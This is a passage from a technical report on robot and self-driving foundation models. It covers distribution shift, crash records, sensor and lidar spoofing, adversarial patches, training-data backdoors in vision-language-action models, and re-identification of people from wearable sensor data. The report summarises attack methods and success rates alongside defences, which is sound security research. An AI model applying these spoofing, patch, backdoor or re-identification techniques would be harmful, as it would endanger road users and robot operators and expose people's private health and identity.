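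Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy in which the developer lets the half-trained policy act, records the situations it gets into, asks an expert what to do in each one, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. After several rounds, the data include the policy's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) restates the method's guarantee that if the successive policies do nearly as well on the recorded situations as the best single policy would have, one picked from them at random will perform comparably to the expert on average.

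Collecting corrections while a flawed policy drives a car is dangerous, because the most useful situations are those just before a crash. A simulator removes the danger but introduces another distribution shift, between simulated and real driving. People who take over a robot by remote control when it gets stuck provide similar corrections more easily.

### Copying a sign of the right action

A policy can also match the demonstrations for the wrong reason. In the standard example, described in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the training images include the dashboard, a network can learn to brake when the light is on instead of responding to the hazard that made the driver brake, such as a child running out. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion.

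A wrong rule can score very well on recorded driving. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, the driver brakes 50 times for 20 frames each, and an indicator light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it is right 99% of the time. It would do equally well on new recordings of human drivers. But a car driving itself by this rule would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

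Covering the light wouldn't solve the problem, because the car's speed and recent movements carry much of the same information. A network that receives the car's previous actions, as DriveVLA-W0's action expert does, could score well by continuing whatever the car was already doing. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this latching. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) cites earlier reports of a version of it, the "inertia problem", in driving policies trained by simple imitation. Under these policies, a stopped car tends to stay stopped, because a stationary car in the recordings is usually still stationary a moment later.

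*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) reports evidence of the problem in realistic imitation tasks, and a remedy that the researchers had validated only in simpler, artificial ones. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models learned people's goals from their choices between pairs of recorded movements. Even after many choices, the models still confused causes with correlates. Ross and colleagues' procedure is more likely to work because it adds pictures in which the light is off and the expert's answer is to brake.

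### Moving the camera

In simulation, researchers can change one condition at a time and measure how much performance drops. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) takes LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and varies the camera, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the arrangement of objects. Different changes cause different failures. Models misjudge where the target is when the camera moves, and they mistake one object for another when extra objects are added.

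*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports how six robot models coped with all of these changes except the wording, which it analyses separately. Their average success rate was 58% with a changed camera and 60% with a changed robot. Changes in lighting reduced success much less. This makes sense because dimmer light changes how a cup looks, while a moved camera changes which movement will reach it.

Scores under the original conditions did not reliably predict these results. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest average before the changes but scored 73.9% after them. OpenPI had ranked below several other models but scored highest after the changes, at 85.3%. The smallest drop was 11 points. Two of the six models were world action models, which combine control with predicting how a scene will change. Their results differed widely, so prediction doesn't seem to guarantee robustness.

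Developers can prevent much of this loss if they know in advance what will change. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) describes a model built to work with different camera arrangements. In simulation, its performance fell by 0.8 percentage points when the cameras were moved to positions not used in training, compared with 16 for π0.5. Both models had four camera views, so extra cameras alone did not prevent π0.5's drop. The comparison comes from VersaCamVLA's own developers.

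*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests, on a real robot, a method that trains a policy to output the same movement from different views of the same moment. With the camera in a position not used in training, the robot put headphones on a stand in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 of 30 for a policy trained on mixed views without the method. With so few trials, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 30% to 64% and 7% to 34%. The new method succeeded in all 30 trials of a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less exact positioning. The remaining failures involved thin objects, poor views and uncertain depth, and matching outputs across views can't supply details that no view captured.

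LIBERO-Plus adds noise to the images but doesn't remove a sensor. Results for wearables suggest that losing a whole sensor can be much worse. Without the accelerometer, LSM-2's score for recognising activities fell by more than half, even though its training had simulated missing sensors.

### Waymo's crash record

Conditions on public roads also change in ways that nobody thought to simulate. The most complete record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

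| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row amounts to about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimated miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight it by the districts where the robotaxis drive, because crashes are generally more common in dense areas. They also raise the human rate for any reported injury, since people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so most of the difference would remain. The benchmark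 doesn't adjust for time of day. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares Waymo with ordinary traffic, which is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On this basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The estimate is based on 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgement of what was worth reporting.

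The two analyses differ most in Austin, where Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 4% more crashes overall, though with little data. The gap is also wide in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35% fewer crashes overall. The analyses cover different crashes and different periods, and Waymo's weighting by district may explain some of the disagreement.

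Newer cars have better safety equipment, so comparing robotaxis with all cars might make their driving look safer than it is. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and still 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars.

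Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the cars' safety advantage is unproven and that, even if they are safer, there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to the complaint that outsiders lack the raw data. Anyone can download the data, and journalists at Understanding AI regularly check how Waymo classifies its crashes and have occasionally found errors. The available evidence supports a large reduction in injury crashes on the roads where Waymo operates. Deaths are much rarer, so comparing death rates takes far more miles.

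The record is less informative about distribution shift. Analysts have objected that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Keeping a car within familiar conditions is a sensible defence against shift, but it means that a good record in Phoenix is little evidence of how the cars would perform in heavy snow in Boston.

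Overall crash rates can also hide changes in the types of crash that occur. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. In Waymo's figures, the rate of injury crashes is 48% lower than the human benchmark for front-to-rear crashes and 96% lower for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. These figures include crashes in which another driver hit the back of a robotaxi.

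### School buses, floods and a blackout

Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Waymo in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix that it said it had finished installing in November.

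Most of the incidents happened after that. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

NHTSA describes cars that slowed or stopped before passing a school bus, so these incidents don't look like simple failures to detect one. The error was in deciding how long to wait, but the published accounts don't show whether a learned policy, a hand-written rule or a person made that decision. A person contributed to at least one incident. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a car that stopped behind a bus in January and drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

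The same summary lists several other unusual situations. In San Antonio in April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected that the water on a road might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway, so the sensors and the software that interprets them had apparently worked. Cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, which led to another recall. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stalled at junctions, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them. The accounts of the construction zones and the blackout give too little detail to show which part of the system failed.

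NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school, causing minor injuries. She had climbed out of a stopped car in a line of traffic, and the robotaxi was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. A line of cars can hide a child from all of a vehicle's sensors, and NHTSA is examining whether the robotaxi was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

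### Driving into glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone and requires a human driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either didn't detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed similar crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

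Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes Tesla may have reported too few crashes because of gaps in its data and labelling.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Of the cases here, this one is the most closely connected to sensor data, but a crash could happen only if a camera or driving network missed something, the warning software failed and the driver did not step in.

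It is also unclear whether the cameras failed to capture the necessary information or the network failed to use it. Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the effects of glare. The name suggests that the software uses the camera chip's readings before the usual image processing, which can reduce very bright areas to a few values. If that is right, some of the lost detail was recoverable. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks for test results and a list of the cars with this feature. It also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

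Other Tesla cases are harder to trace to the sensors. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted news-agency report, describes an investigation of 2.88 million cars that NHTSA began in October 2025. It concerned 58 reports of violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some owners complained that the system had misidentified the signals, and others that it had not stopped completely, which could be a fault in control rather than in recognition. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition, based on a handful of reports, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* (2026).

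In some crashes, it is unclear whether the driving system was involved. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares on a closed freeway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed this.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

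Tesla used radar as well as cameras until 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's argument for dropping radar, which was that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Musk also said that once the cameras had become good, adding radar made the combined signal noisier.

Radar locates objects less precisely than a camera, and the echo from a metal sign above the road can resemble one from a stopped car. When the two sensors disagree, the software has to decide whether to brake. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it also brakes for the false alarms of both, but requiring both to agree makes it miss any obstacle that either sensor misses.

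The comparison with human eyes is weaker. It suggests that cameras could let a car drive about as well as a person, but people also crash in fog and glare, and careful drivers slow down when they can't see. Jalopnik asks why a car shouldn't use sensors that work where eyes don't, and claims that the conditions in the NHTSA case have little effect on radar or lidar. This is fair for radar but overstates how well lidar works, because fog and dust scatter laser light. Direct sunlight affects lidar less than cameras, because lidar supplies its own light.

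Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, and their crash record is much better documented than Tesla's. But comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the value of the extra sensors, because Waymo also uses detailed maps, limits where its cars drive and has remote staff, while Tesla sells a supervised system for use almost anywhere. The nine low-visibility crashes are better evidence of that value, because each occurred in conditions where another type of sensor might have detected the obstacle.

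Extra sensors help less when they fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar never miss an obstacle in clear weather, but in fog, which affects one encounter in 100, the camera misses 10% of obstacles and the lidar 20%. Overall, the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the lidar one in 500. If these failures were independent, both sensors would miss the same obstacle once in 500,000 encounters. But the same fog affects them both. Even if their misses within fog are independent of each other, both miss 2% of obstacles in fog, or one in 5,000 overall, which is a hundred times as often.

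Redundant sensors also can't help a model that detects a situation and then responds wrongly. Flooded roads are as rare in lidar recordings as in camera images, and a third sensor would not have made the San Antonio car stop.

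## Deliberate interference with sensors and training data

People can deliberately mislead sensors, as fog and glare do by accident. They often need no access to the model's software, because its input begins as light, sound or movement in places they can reach. For example, someone could leave a printed sheet on a table in front of a robot even if a password protects the network's weights. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that robot models are highly susceptible to physical interference of this kind. In another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), 29 of 58 recorded attacks start with a sensor signal or raw observation.

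An attacker can also choose when and where to interfere. Two sensors that rarely fail together by chance may fail together whenever someone interferes with both, so average failure rates are a poor measure of security.

Attackers can interfere with the sensor, the scene in front of it or the training data. Researchers carried out all the attacks described here in simulations or controlled tests, so the success rates show what is possible under those conditions, not how often anyone attempts such attacks elsewhere.

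### False readings from an instrument

An accelerometer or gyroscope chip contains a tiny mass that shifts when the device moves. Sound at a suitable pitch can make this mass vibrate, and the chip then outputs readings for movement that isn't happening. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) examined how such sound, played from several metres away, could influence systems that rely on these chips. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) lists self-balancing scooters, smartphones and virtual-reality headsets among the affected devices. These studies are older than today's sensor foundation models, but a model that uses motion data from a wearable device would receive the same false readings.

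Sound can also disturb a robot's camera. Some cameras use a motion sensor to steady the picture, and sound can make the sensor register false shaking, so the correction blurs the image. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this and seven other kinds of interference with cameras and microphones. They simulated each at three strengths, tested four vision-language-action models on LIBERO's tasks, and then checked the results on a real arm. The models' vulnerability varied with the task and the kind of interference. They report that adding disturbed recordings to the training data made the models more robust and preserved their performance on clean data.

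Varying the training images to protect a model can teach it to ignore useful information. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports that a simple spotlight disrupted a model in simulation and that this kind of training seemed to solve the problem. Real-world experiments then showed that the model had merely learned to ignore colour. A robot with this defence could have trouble picking out a red block among others of the same shape.

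An attacker can fool a lidar scanner with laser light that the scanner registers as its own returning pulses. This can add points where there is nothing or remove the points that belong to a real object. Earlier experiments had worked at distances of up to 15 metres and on vehicles travelling at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, targeted a car travelling at 60 km/h from a device beside the road, starting about 110 metres away. They hid objects at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance.

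Sato and colleagues ran the tests on a private road. A person drove the car in the high-speed tests, so those tests measured the effect on the lidar data, not on the driving. The researchers also tested a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. In the test that removed an object from the lidar data, they limited the vehicle to 5 km/h to avoid damage, and it failed to detect an object the size of an SUV. Autoware isn't a foundation model, but a foundation model would have received the same incomplete scans.

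Manufacturers have made newer scanners harder to mislead. Some randomise the timing of their pulses, which stops an attacker from predicting where the scanner is pointing and placing false points precisely. Others use pulse fingerprinting, spacing their pulses in a recognisable way and rejecting returns that don't match. Fingerprinting greatly weakened an earlier method of removing points from the scan, but Sato and colleagues developed one that still removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted part of the view. A more elaborate fingerprint would either need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or shorten the scanner's range.

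Neither check is likely to help against mirrors, because a mirror redirects the scanner's own pulses. In controlled real-world experiments reported in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors alone made false obstacles appear and real ones disappear.

Other sensors can provide a check that doesn't depend on the laser pulses. Many vehicles work out their position by matching lidar scans to a map, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that false returns shifted the estimated position of real vehicles by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) compares the lidar estimate with one calculated from inertial sensors, and reports that this accurately detects the interference and reduces the position error. Inertial estimates drift, so they are most useful over short distances. An attacker can also disturb inertial sensors with sound, but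 would then have to interfere with both instruments consistently.

A camera can also reveal false lidar data. According to the review *SoK* (2025), false lidar returns lead to a collision when the software relies mainly on lidar. But as with cameras and radar, the software needs a rule for when the camera and lidar disagree. An attacker who knows the rule can exploit it by hiding a real obstacle from the lidar or making it detect a false one.

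### Printed patterns in the scene

To make a disruptive pattern, researchers keep a trained network's weights fixed and adjust the pattern's colours to make the network's output, or the embeddings that lead to it, as wrong as possible. The result often looks like coloured noise, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how to make more natural-looking patterns.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a 25-centimetre square pattern using full access to one robot model, FastWAM. They placed it under objects in LIBERO's simulated scenes and tested it on four other models without adapting it. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with 400 trials per entry. TAPDreamer and DRIFT are earlier methods, which the researchers also applied to FastWAM.

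| Model | No pattern | Random pattern | TAPDreamer | DRIFT | New pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 41.5 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 41.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 55.3 | 49.3 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 34.8 | 24.3 |

The random pattern, used as a control, caused more than half of FastWAM's total drop, so that model was already sensitive to an unfamiliar square on the table. Random colours affected the other four models much less, and most of their losses came from the optimised pattern's design. *VLAGuard* (2026) found a similar split for OpenVLA, a widely used open model, which failed in 23% of simulated trials with no pattern, 50% with a random one and 100% with an optimised one.

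The pattern's position also mattered. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved it to a fixed spot on the table, away from the objects, the four other models completed 50% to 91% of tasks. When they put it under the second object in two-object tasks, only 10 of 300 trials succeeded. In 87% of the failures, the robot had handled the first object correctly, so an attacker could choose which part of a task goes wrong. These figures all come from simulation, though printed copies of the pattern also disrupted a real robot.

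Attacks are harder in real scenes because these contain more clutter, blur and changes of angle. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a pattern made a real robot fail in every tested run, though the attacker had no access to the robot's model. However, the paper describes only three trials with the pattern in different positions.

One defence uses information that a printed pattern can't change. A robot measures the angles of its own joints, so software that knows the arm's shape and the camera's position can calculate where the arm should appear in the picture. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, noticed that many patterns either hide the arm from the model or produce embeddings like those of a second arm. They compare the expected position with the places where the embeddings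 resemble an arm:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k p_k d_k^2}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the resemblance found in image square $k$, and $d_k$ is the distance from that square to the nearest square where the arm should be. If 30% of the resemblance is 8 squares away from the arm and the rest is on it, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 64}$, or about 4.4. If 5% is one square away and the rest is on the arm, $D$ is about 0.2. When $D$ is too high, the software makes the network ignore the squares that contribute most to the mismatch.

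On a real robot arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a pattern and 5 of 20 with one. Adding the defence raised that to 16 of 20. In simulations without an attack, the defence changed success rates only slightly, by between −3 and +2 percentage points. The researchers also designed patterns specifically to evade the check. The patterns that evaded it were hardly more disruptive than random noise, although this test covered only one model, one type of attack and one set of tasks.

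The method needs accurate camera calibration and trustworthy joint readings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss patterns that change how a model represents an object without affecting the arm. They didn't test it on the pattern from Liu, Lin and colleagues, which disrupts how a robot handles a chosen object.

### Hidden triggers in the training data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from altered training examples and shows only when a particular trigger is present. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

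In *State Backdoor* (2026), Guo, Jiang and colleagues used the starting position of a robot arm as the trigger. They altered 10% of the demonstrations (ten, with 100 demonstrations per task) so that this position was paired with actions that made the task fail. They needed no access to the victim's model or training software.

The researchers trained five kinds of model on the altered data and tested them on five tasks with a real, low-cost arm. With the trigger, the models failed 90% to 98% of the time. Without it, success rates were less than 4 percentage points below those of models trained on clean data. The main results don't include the failure rate of a clean model started from the trigger position, so the unusual start may explain some of the failures. The attacker also needs a way to set the arm's position, and Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician would have one.

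Several standard defences barely helped. The arm's position isn't part of the camera image, so compressing the image to half quality still left an 86% failure rate. It also made the robot worse at its normal tasks. Semantic Shield, which directs a model's attention to meaningful parts of the picture during training, lowered the average failure rate only from 90.0% to 89.7%. Checking the data itself might work better. If someone changes the recorded commands but not the video, software could look for commands that don't match the arm's movement.

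Making a robot complete a different task is harder than making it fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two altered demonstrations for every 200 ordinary ones to try to make a robot put a certain cup on a plate whenever the cup was on the table, whatever its instructions were. In 80 trials on a real arm, the robot put the cup on the plate 46 times and failed its instructed task 72 times. A clean model tested without the cup also failed 30 of 80 trials, so the backdoor did not cause all 72 failures.

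In simulation, the method redirected the robot in 78% of trials on average, compared with 16% for the best earlier method. The attacker in this study controls both the training and the data. *BadVLA* (2025) makes a similar assumption and argues that this is realistic when a company pays an outside service to train its model. But control over training may not be essential. In one simulated test, Huang and colleagues replaced their special training procedure with a simpler one, and the success rate fell only from 86% to 69%. The rate was 20% when they kept the special procedure but did not optimise the trigger. Optimising the trigger still required access to a model.

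Further training on clean demonstrations lowered the attack's success rate in the same test from 86% to 73%. It also cut the robot's success rate at its normal tasks from 95% to 90%, so some of the apparent protection may have come from making the robot worse overall.

### Do models share the same weaknesses?

Developers of vision-language-action models often reuse the same vision encoders, such as DINOv2, and fine-tune the same public models, so a single attack could affect many systems. BadEncoder, a method described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), puts a backdoor in the vision encoder, and any model built on that encoder could inherit it. An attacker could also use a public model to design a pattern that causes errors, then try it on a company's private version of that model.

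The evidence is mixed on how well printed patterns work across different models and tasks. Liu, Lin and colleagues' pattern worked on all four models that it wasn't designed for, and π0 completed even fewer tasks than FastWAM did. But TAPDreamer's patterns lowered success on those four models by only 2 to 4 percentage points more than random colours did. Wang and colleagues tested whether patterns designed on one set of tasks also work on others. Two methods that reduced OpenVLA's success almost to zero had little effect on π0 in some sets of tasks.

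Commercial products may differ even more. In a study of traffic-sign recognition summarised by daily.dev, a news aggregator, some attacks worked every time against particular commercial systems but were unreliable against others. One reason was that the systems remember where they have detected a sign.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a shared encoder. The models in the table perform the same simulated tasks with the same arm and camera views, which could also help a pattern transfer between them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training otherwise identical models with different encoders.

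Attacks that alter training data seem to transfer between models more reliably, because every model trained on the data can learn the trigger. Guo and colleagues' backdoor worked in all five kinds of model, and which model they used to choose the trigger made little difference.

Checking large collections by hand isn't practical. One person would need more than three years of full-time work to watch RoboJEPA's 6,692 hours of training data. The size also makes an attack harder, since tampering with even 1% of the data would mean altering or adding about 67 hours of recordings. The small datasets used for fine-tuning are easier targets, but a company can realistically inspect a few hundred demonstrations.

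Dataset owners can also protect themselves by adding a harmless trigger to their recordings before sharing them, then testing whether someone else's model responds to it. In tests, Guo and colleagues used the models' responses to identify the correct trigger from a set of candidates, and succeeded 97% of the time.

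## What sensor models can reveal about people

Sensor recordings can harm the people they describe even if nobody tampers with the data. Someone who wears a watch to count steps may not expect the recording to reveal her age or her use of antidepressants, or to show that she took part in another study under a different code number.

A model can learn traits such as age and fitness without labels. Suppose it has to fill in ten hidden minutes of heart rate during a brisk walk. Older people generally have lower maximum heart rates, and fit people have lower heart rates at the same pace, so an embedding that contains something equivalent to age and fitness lowers the reconstruction error. A model can also learn about leg length and work schedule this way, because leg length affects the rhythm of a stride and a job affects when a person gets up.

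### Traits that nobody asked for

SensorFM receives only one-minute summaries, but its embeddings reveal a good deal about how people live. The table gives the AUC of linear probes from Narayanswamy and colleagues. Medicaid is public health insurance, mainly for low-income Americans.

| Trait | Demographics alone | SensorFM embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 0.637 | 0.912 |
| Smoking | 0.629 | 0.870 |
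| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | 0.594 | 0.819 |
| On Medicaid | 0.589 | 0.814 |
| Disability | 0.600 | 0.753 |

The embeddings must contain more than demographics, since demographics alone predict who has Medicaid only slightly better than guessing. But predictions from the embeddings are often wrong about individuals. Their F1 score for Medicaid is 0.416, so an insurer who acted on these predictions would misjudge many customers.

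Narayanswamy and colleagues also gave the probes demographic data alongside the embeddings. This raised the correlation for a 30-year heart-risk score by 0.283 with the smallest model and by 0.042 with the largest. They suggest that larger models had already learned demographic traits implicitly. They report smaller gains for larger models in 33 of 35 tasks, but their table lists only 31 tasks, and the largest model has the smallest gain, or ties for it, in 29 of them.

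A more accurate model also has less room to improve, which could explain part of the pattern. The direct evidence is stronger. The correlation between predicted and true weight rose from 0.36 in the smallest model to 0.81 in the largest. The evidence for sex is weaker because it consists of groupings on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings.

Bed sensors reveal health information too. Kjaer and colleagues detected self-reported diabetes with an AUROC of 0.853 using only BCG-FM's embeddings, compared with 0.786 using age, sex and body-mass index. The average AUROC over 15 conditions was only 0.678, and some conditions were barely detectable.

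Consent is difficult because developers can fit new probes to old embeddings. The people in SensorFM's training data agreed to the use of their de-identified data for research and for developing health and wellness products, but nobody could have told them everything that later probes might reveal.

### Recognising the same person again

Removing names does little to anonymize sensor data if the signal itself identifies the person. When Kjaer and colleagues plotted BCG-FM's embeddings, recordings from the same person formed clusters. In a similarity search, the top match came from the right person 92.5% of the time, but they don't report how many people the search included.

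This ability comes partly from the training method, which rewards the model for matching different nights from the same sleeper. Each person also usually sleeps in the same bed every night, so the mattress may have helped the model match them.

Gait has received more study. *Walking fingerprinting* (2023) identified all 32 people in a supervised study from wrist recordings made while each walked for 6 to 10 minutes. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, then tried the method on data from a national health survey whose participants wore a wristband for a week of ordinary life. The researchers want to use gait as a measure of health, since a change in someone's walk might be an early sign of disease.

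The software first finds stretches of walking. For each second of walking, it counts how often each pair of acceleration values occurs 0.15, 0.30 or 0.45 seconds apart, which gives 432 numbers. A separate classifier for each participant then uses these numbers to estimate whether that participant was the person walking.

The table shows how often the right person ranked first. "Mixed" means the researchers drew the training and test seconds at random from the same pool of walking. The first two rows come from earlier studies by the same group.

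| Walking data per person | People | Mixed | Later day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 minutes, supervised | 32 | 100% | not tested |
| Under 1 minute | 153 | 98% | 54% |
| 3 minutes, daily life | 100 | 78% | 28% |
| 3 minutes, daily life | 13,367 (later day: 10,770) | 9.7% | 0.03% |
| The same, best variant | 13,367 (later day: 10,770) | 41% | 5.2% |
| 30 minutes, daily life | 15,374 | 65% | 3.5% |

The mixed test is easier because training and test data can contain neighbouring seconds of the same walk, recorded with the same shoes and strap position. An attacker linking two datasets usually faces conditions closer to the later-day test. The last row may understate the risk because its result comes from a faster but less precise walking detector. With the more precise one, Koffman and colleagues identified 27% of 1,541 people on a later day, when guessing would identify fewer than 0.1%.

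*Slice it up* (2023) describes another approach, which compares short slices of smartwatch signals directly instead of training a classifier for each person. It cites a review of 72 studies in which most methods needed very little data to re-identify someone. Koffman and colleagues' results suggest that this depends heavily on the size of the group and the time between recordings.

Radio signals can identify people who carry no device, because a walking body changes the reflections of a Wi-Fi signal. *Gait Recognition Using WiFi Signals* (Wang, Liu and Shahzad, 2016) reports 79% accuracy in identifying which of 50 people was walking, in tests in a single room.

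### One person among five million

Suppose a method is 95% accurate among 50 people. To rank first, the right person has to score higher than 49 others. If each of the others has the same independent chance $q$ of scoring higher than the right person, then

$$(1-q)^{49} = 0.95$$

which gives $q \approx 0.00105$, or about one in 950. Among 1,000 people, the right person would rank first only 35% of the time. Among five million, about 5,200 strangers would score higher. To reach 95% accuracy in a group that large, a method would need to bring $q$ down to about one in 100 million.

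However, the formula underestimates the attacker's chances. If we fit it to the 78% that Koffman and colleagues achieved among 100 people, it predicts almost no correct matches among 13,367, but they got 9.7%. The formula assumes that everyone is equally easy to confuse with others, while some people have an unusual walk and remain recognisable in a large crowd. We can't tell from a result on 50 people how many such people there are.

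A shortlist may also be enough for an attacker. In the mixed test, one version of Koffman and colleagues' method put the right person in the top 1% of candidates, a list of about 134 people, 96% of the time. With five million people, the top 1% would be 50,000, but the attacker may have other information that narrows the list. If sex halves it, year of birth divides it by 50 and home city divides it by another 50, ten people remain. The real list would probably be longer, because people with similar walks already tend to be similar in age and sex. In the test on a later day, the top 1% included the right person only 23% to 32% of the time, depending on the version, so most shortlists would omit the right person.

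### What summaries hide

Some health studies release only the overall size of each acceleration, partly to protect privacy, but most predictions get worse without the direction. When Xu and colleagues tested their next-patch model, the AUROC for Parkinson's disease fell from 75.0 with all three axes to 65.8 with only the overall size. For antidepressant use, it fell from 81.3 to 77.6.

Leaving out direction has a doubtful privacy benefit and clearly doesn't make a recording anonymous. In all their experiments, Koffman and colleagues identified people using only the overall size of each measurement, which they chose because it doesn't change when a wristband turns on the arm. They did not test whether using all three axes would identify more people, so we don't know how much leaving out direction helps, if at all.

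Averaging over time probably protects identity better. Five-second averages, like the UK Biobank data Xu and colleagues used, erase the patterns within a stride that Koffman and colleagues' method depends on. Such averages do less to hide traits such as age, which SensorFM estimates well from even coarser summaries.

Some studies do release their detailed data. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) uses raw three-axis recordings from four large studies in Britain, China and the United States. Anyone can download the recordings from one of these, the American survey that Koffman and colleagues used.

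### Comparing the remedies

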